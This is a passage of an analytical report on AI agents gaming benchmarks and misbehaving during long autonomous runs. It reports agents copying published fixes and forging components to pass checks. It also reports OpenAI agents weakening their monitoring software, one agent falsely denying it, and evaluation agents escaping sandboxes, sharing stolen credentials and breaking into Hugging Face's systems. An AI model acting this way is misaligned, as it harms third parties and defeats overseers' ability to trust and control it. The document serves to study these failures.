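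The 63% figure makes Opus look more dependent on published fixes than it was. It implies that Opus retrieved the fix on about 400 tasks and worked out its own on about 236. With the leaks closed, it solved about 534. If those included all 236 and none that it had previously failed, the other 298 or so were tasks where it had earlier retrieved the fix. The open environment therefore led Opus to copy fixes that, in roughly three-quarters of cases, it could apparently have worked out itself.

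A vendor's measurements of its competitors' models deserve some caution, but another group obtained a similar ratio. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, describes a leading model that copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them, or 68%. The paper also cites *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which closed similar leaks and repaired 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, one model failed 186 tasks it had previously passed and passed 15 it had previously failed.

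These re-runs cannot rule out that a model remembers a published fix from its training. A restricted environment may also block legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, so some of the lost passes may not have depended on finding a published fix. Retrieving a fix invalidates the score as a measure of whether the agent can solve the problem, but a developer who asks for a bug to be fixed may still be pleased with an existing repair.

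### Repaired tasks and new shortcuts

Dan and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro also marked honest work as failed. In at least 141 of its 731 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions left out, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. They repaired or removed 480 tasks in total. In one task, the hidden test required an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions didn't say so. No agent had solved that task before the repair, and all five systems tested afterwards did.

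With these repairs, and with network access limited to the model itself, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. Current models can therefore score high on this benchmark without looking up the answers.

Closing one leak led a few agents to another shortcut. When they could no longer download a software component, they forged one outside the files they were submitting. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and a third model, Inkling, did it too. The forgeries passed in the agents' own environments but failed when the evaluators applied the submitted changes to a clean copy. These cases are rare compared with the hundreds of tasks that agents solved with the leak closed.

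A clean copy can't expose every false pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* examined 100 of the 642 repaired tasks and found a way to pass 23 of them without a proper solution. One passing program was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. These exploits don't show how often the agents behind the high scores used them. The same audit found exploits for only two of 62 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, so a cheating rate from one benchmark is a poor predictor of the rate on another.

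Developers now report making similar repairs. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating. After fixing the leak of project history, Poolside reviewed its models' runs and found no significant cheating, though it searched only for specific strategies.

### Newer models and planted shortcuts

Results for models from the autumn of 2026 vary too much for a single rate to describe them. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in September by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants a clue to the answer in the agent's files. A run counts as cheating if the agent follows the clue and tries to use what it finds, even though the task calls for independent work. Merely coming across the clue doesn't count.

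Average cheating scores across ten kinds of task ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. One kind measures how far a model's estimates shift towards the user's opinion, so the average isn't purely the share of runs with cheating. GPT-6 Astra averaged 47%, with 0% on software tasks and 100% on tedious calculations that it had to do without code.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein to show its manager what it could do, and a checking program had rejected seven designs. The agent searched for a colleague's submission, reasoned that it shouldn't look at or copy that work, and opened the file in the next step. This resembles the late cheating in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where the agent also knew it shouldn't cheat. Across the benchmark, agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less.

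Phan and colleagues also found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three current ones on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found, so better exploration explains only part of the rise in cheating. This seems to conflict with AISI's finding of no clear trend, but the two studies used different tasks, and five models are too few to settle whether there is one.

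The software that runs the loop can affect cheating as much as the model does. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of runs with its developer's own agent software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%. These averages exclude the measure of agreement with the user. Phan and colleagues don't identify which feature of the software caused the difference, so the results don't show that the number of iterations was responsible.

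A later benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan gives much lower cheating rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, while models from several other companies reached 10% or more. Opus 5.5 scored 11.2% on CheatBench, so some of the difference comes from the tests. Lower rates on a different benchmark therefore don't establish that the newest models cheat less than their predecessors, though they may well do so. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't use the planted opportunities to cheat.

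In November, METR updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The contrast METR described in May has therefore persisted in newer models.

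The choice of tasks also limits how far the audits' findings apply to agents in general. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to judge success, and that data from inside OpenAI show a slower increase in the length of real tasks that agents can handle. If he is right, evaluators have mostly studied tasks that give a loop its best feedback. Those tasks also give an agent a definite score to exploit, so the audits could overstate both error correction and exploitation.

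### Task length is not the number of iterations

METR's finding about long tasks can't show that cheating becomes more likely as a run goes on, because a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent 20 iterations or 500. Longer tasks are also harder and have more parts that a check may fail to cover.

Dan and colleagues compared successful and failed runs by three open-weight models. The typical failed run generated 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one, probably because agents work longer when they are stuck, so run length alone doesn't show whether repeated loops help. With run length held constant, an agent that tested its code after its last edit had about twice the odds of solving the task. This correlation supports the error-correction view, but agents that are already close to a solution may be more likely to run a final test.

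Cursor's results allow a slightly better comparison because they include the same models at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. Higher settings probably lead to longer runs. The table shows how scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of similar tasks in several programming languages, changed between the lowest and highest settings tested.

| Model and settings | Gain with leaks open | Gain with leaks closed |
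|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, low to max | 11.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low to max | 8.9 points | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high to max | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-5.5, medium to extra high | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4, high to extra high | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

After Cursor closed the leaks that gave agents access to published fixes, Opus 4.8 kept about two-thirds of its gain from extra effort, and Opus 4.7 kept nearly all of it. Most of the gain for these two models was therefore real, but some depended on those fixes. The changes for the other three models are small enough to be due to chance.

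In a footnote to Cursor's results, Jain notes that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. This is the closest evidence to a direct test of persistence, although he gives no figures. It is consistent with *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they had a way to stop.

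## Records and incidents from agents at work

Companies have also published accounts of agents that worked for days on projects not designed to study cheating. Two accounts from the summer of 2026 are unusually detailed, and they describe opposite outcomes. Anthropic's agents wrote a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days of trial and error. OpenAI's agents spent days on security tasks, many of which no model had ever solved, and broke into another company's systems to look for answers.

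### A proof checker in the loop

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how, in August 2026, a team of Claude agents rewrote a version of that proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote no other mathematics.

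A Lean proof spells out every step from the axioms and from theorems already proved. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. When a proof is rejected, the agent reads the error message, revises the proof and submits it again. On the ninth day, for example, a file failed because of an "ambiguous term". The agent worked out that Lean's library uses the name Gamma for two different things, and decided to write out the full name of the one it meant.

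This loop comes close to the sound check in the simple model of revision. Lean rejects wrong proofs, and later work can't break a theorem once Lean has accepted it. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end. Anthropic reports that the final proof uses about 29,500 of them, so less than 3% of the finished theorems went unused. Anthropic doesn't say how many proofs Lean rejected, so a fix rate can't be calculated from these figures.

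The checker was not enough on its own. In several earlier attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents used the tree to decide what to prove next, so they did not have to remember the whole project. The tree seems to have helped them the way Serval's reminders of the true count helped a model that had lost its place. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate.

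Unlike many agents, these agents also had the advantage of knowing that an honest solution existed and roughly how it went. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result does show that agents can complete a very long argument when a reliable check covers every step. In November, 1,000 agents running on a newer model formalised the proof in 30 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

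### False statements along the way

Lean rejects bad proofs, but a rejection doesn't show an agent that the statement itself is false, so the agent could keep trying to prove it indefinitely. A false lemma is an impossible task, like a coding problem with a broken test. To avoid this, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early.

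These reviews sometimes missed errors. On the last morning, an agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma because it had argued for one case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma. That afternoon, an agent checking its own work without outside feedback noticed that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, where the step isn't valid. Less than three hours later, an agent found the same kind of mistake in a lemma it had already approved, but only after another agent objected.

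The agents could change a statement that turned out to be false. This gave them an honest option when a task was impossible, as requesting human help did in *ImpossibleBench*. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54 p.m. The final theorem stayed fixed. If the agents had been free to change it too, they could have made the whole project trivial.

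Anthropic's account includes false lemmas, abandoned plans and poor estimates, but no attempt to trick the checker. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because Claude chose most of the published excerpts and Anthropic released them to explain a success.

### What people still have to verify

An agent could cheat in Lean by leaving a placeholder in the proof, by adding the result as an axiom, or by proving something other than what people meant. Software can detect the first two. Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the proof had contained a placeholder or relied on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. On the night the agents finished, one of them told the project's readers not to call the theorem formalised until the recheck was complete.

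The kernel can also have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Anthropic guarded against this by running the proof through a second, independently written kernel. A proof that exploited a bug in one kernel would probably fail in the other.

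A person has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. This is fairly easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement mentions only whole numbers and powers. A comparison tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file, and the team derived the standard library's own version from it. A mistaken definition elsewhere in the 13 million lines could not weaken that result, but it could mislead someone who took a theorem from the middle of the proof. Several of these intermediate theorems have famous names but cover only the special cases that this proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results.

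Other projects give people much more to compare. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the startup Axiom Math reports that its agents, directed by its staff, formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem lists them all as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, so a reader has to check the definition of every family and exception before trusting the formal statement.

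The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A checker makes such errors hard to miss because it stops at gaps that a human reader might overlook. Scientific American reports that systems from another company, Math, Inc., can also find and correct minor errors in papers. In these projects, the loop corrects errors in other people's work as well as the agents' own.

The translation into Lean is the weak point. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that Axiom's prover translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. If the model mistranslates the problem, the checker can pass a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes a later project in which Axiom's agents translated the Stacks Project,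 a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. A library like that has no single final statement to compare, and each of its theorems could differ subtly from the original and still pass.

In the Fermat proof, the checker made the agents write correct mathematics, but nothing required them to make the library easy for people to read or maintain. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean and its library changed 26% of the proof files.

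### OpenAI's published cases

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October, ABC News reported on two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes obstacles to finishing its task without meaning to escape oversight.

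Over-persistence is a plausible explanation, since an agent that has learned to clear obstacles may treat monitoring as another obstacle. It doesn't explain as well why one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done. These cases also aren't clearly reward hacking, because weakening a monitor doesn't help an agent pass a check on its task unless the monitor was blocking something the agent needed. A count of misbehaving agents can therefore include failures that have little to do with exploiting a score.

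### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each task asks the agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards in order to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it set out the events:

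| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that can't reach a file it needs leaves a note asking other agents for it. |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. |
| 26 June | Agents in the security evaluation gain administrator access to a shared internal service. |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI closes the known routes and resumes testing. |
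| 8 July | Agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face login credentials and shares them with the others. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert starts the investigation. |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use a lab's AI model in its defence, but the model's safeguards hindered the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

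Impossible or nearly impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents rarely gave up on a task. AISI's misconfigured task had a similar effect on a single agent, but this case involved hundreds of evaluation tasks and a shared set of messages.

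OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their restrictions and join the exchange of messages. Few records of real incidents compare shorter and longer runs, so this is valuable evidence for the view that long loops find exploits. The mixed-task model could explain part of this increase without any change in the agent. A longer run also gives an agent more time to come across what others have written.

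But the messages did change what some agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that it should not attack Hugging Face and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as if someone with authority had approved the attack. Other agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues from this and two other incidents that safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups.

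### Cheating that continued after the answer was found

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. Some had read the public description of ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness in the program, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, in many cases days after they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the continued attacks didn't raise their scores.

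The simple models assume that a loop ends when the check accepts a submission. These agents were working towards a check they only imagined, and they received no signal that they could stop. Their belief in a stricter grader led them to a more serious exploit rather than back to honest work, probably because many saw no honest route to an answer. Developers who repair a weak check may get a similar result on impossible tasks unless the agent can report that the task is impossible. OpenAI now says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

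Training had changed the model before the incident, so the incident is not clean evidence of how a fixed model behaves in a loop. OpenAI found that cheating and probing had increased during one of the model's training runs. Some of that behaviour had earned a reward, which made it more likely to recur. Some training tasks were also accidentally impossible. In one, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents but had no internet access, so it tried to get out of its restricted environment. Repetition during training may therefore have contributed as much to the incident as repetition during the evaluation.

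OpenAI later built an evaluation to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. An ordinary coding session should therefore carry much less risk than these runs did, though OpenAI is judging its own product.

People also missed chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. In late June, responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on this evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

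METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the agents' transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident, so this may be another form of models' leniency towards their own work.

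### Rates from tests and data from ordinary use

For some kinds of misbehaviour, companies publish rates as well as cases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Most could not be solved inside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

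If these figures carry over to real work, an agent's response to an impossible task can improve a great deal from one version to the next. They may not carry over fully, because Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, apart from Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The test also compares models rather than run lengths, so it can't show whether the rate rises with more iterations.

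Data from ordinary use could fill that gap. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Records on this scale include uneventful sessions that incident reports leave out. To be relevant to the dispute, they would have to show, for sessions of different lengths, how often an agent recovers after a failed test, how often the user steps in, and how often someone later reverts the agent's changes.

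Each of these measures can mislead. An agent that "recovers" from a failed test may have repaired the program or special-cased the test. A user may interrupt because the agent is going wrong or because the user has changed their mind. Developers revert bad changes only if they notice them, and they are likely to miss a successful exploit. Long sessions tend to involve harder work, which could by itself raise the share of changes that developers revert. Interactive sessions may understate the risk of leaving an agent alone for days, because a person is on hand to answer questions or call off an impossible task.

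### Missing denominators and silent repairs

Whether 19 incidents are alarming or reassuring depends on whether they came from 1,000 long runs or ten million. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation runs while investigating the Hugging Face incident, but it chose which cases to publish, so the 19 may not include everything such a review would find. Companies also differ in how much they disclose. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, an outside researcher named Torr says that some may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face. A company with a long list of incidents may be looking harder or be more willing to publish what it finds.

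Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether long runs cause them, because it would include no shorter runs on the same tasks for comparison. OpenAI's comparison by length of work partly provides this for one evaluation, but it measures only how often agents joined the exchange of messages, not how many more tasks they solved honestly with the extra time.

Incident lists also leave out every mistake that an agent fixed before any harm occurred. Anthropic's account of the Fermat project describes three false statements that agents caught before the proof was finished, two of which had already passed a review. Nobody would have reported any of them as an incident. They are public only because Anthropic published part of the agents' reasoning, and most companies keep the equivalent records of everyday work private.
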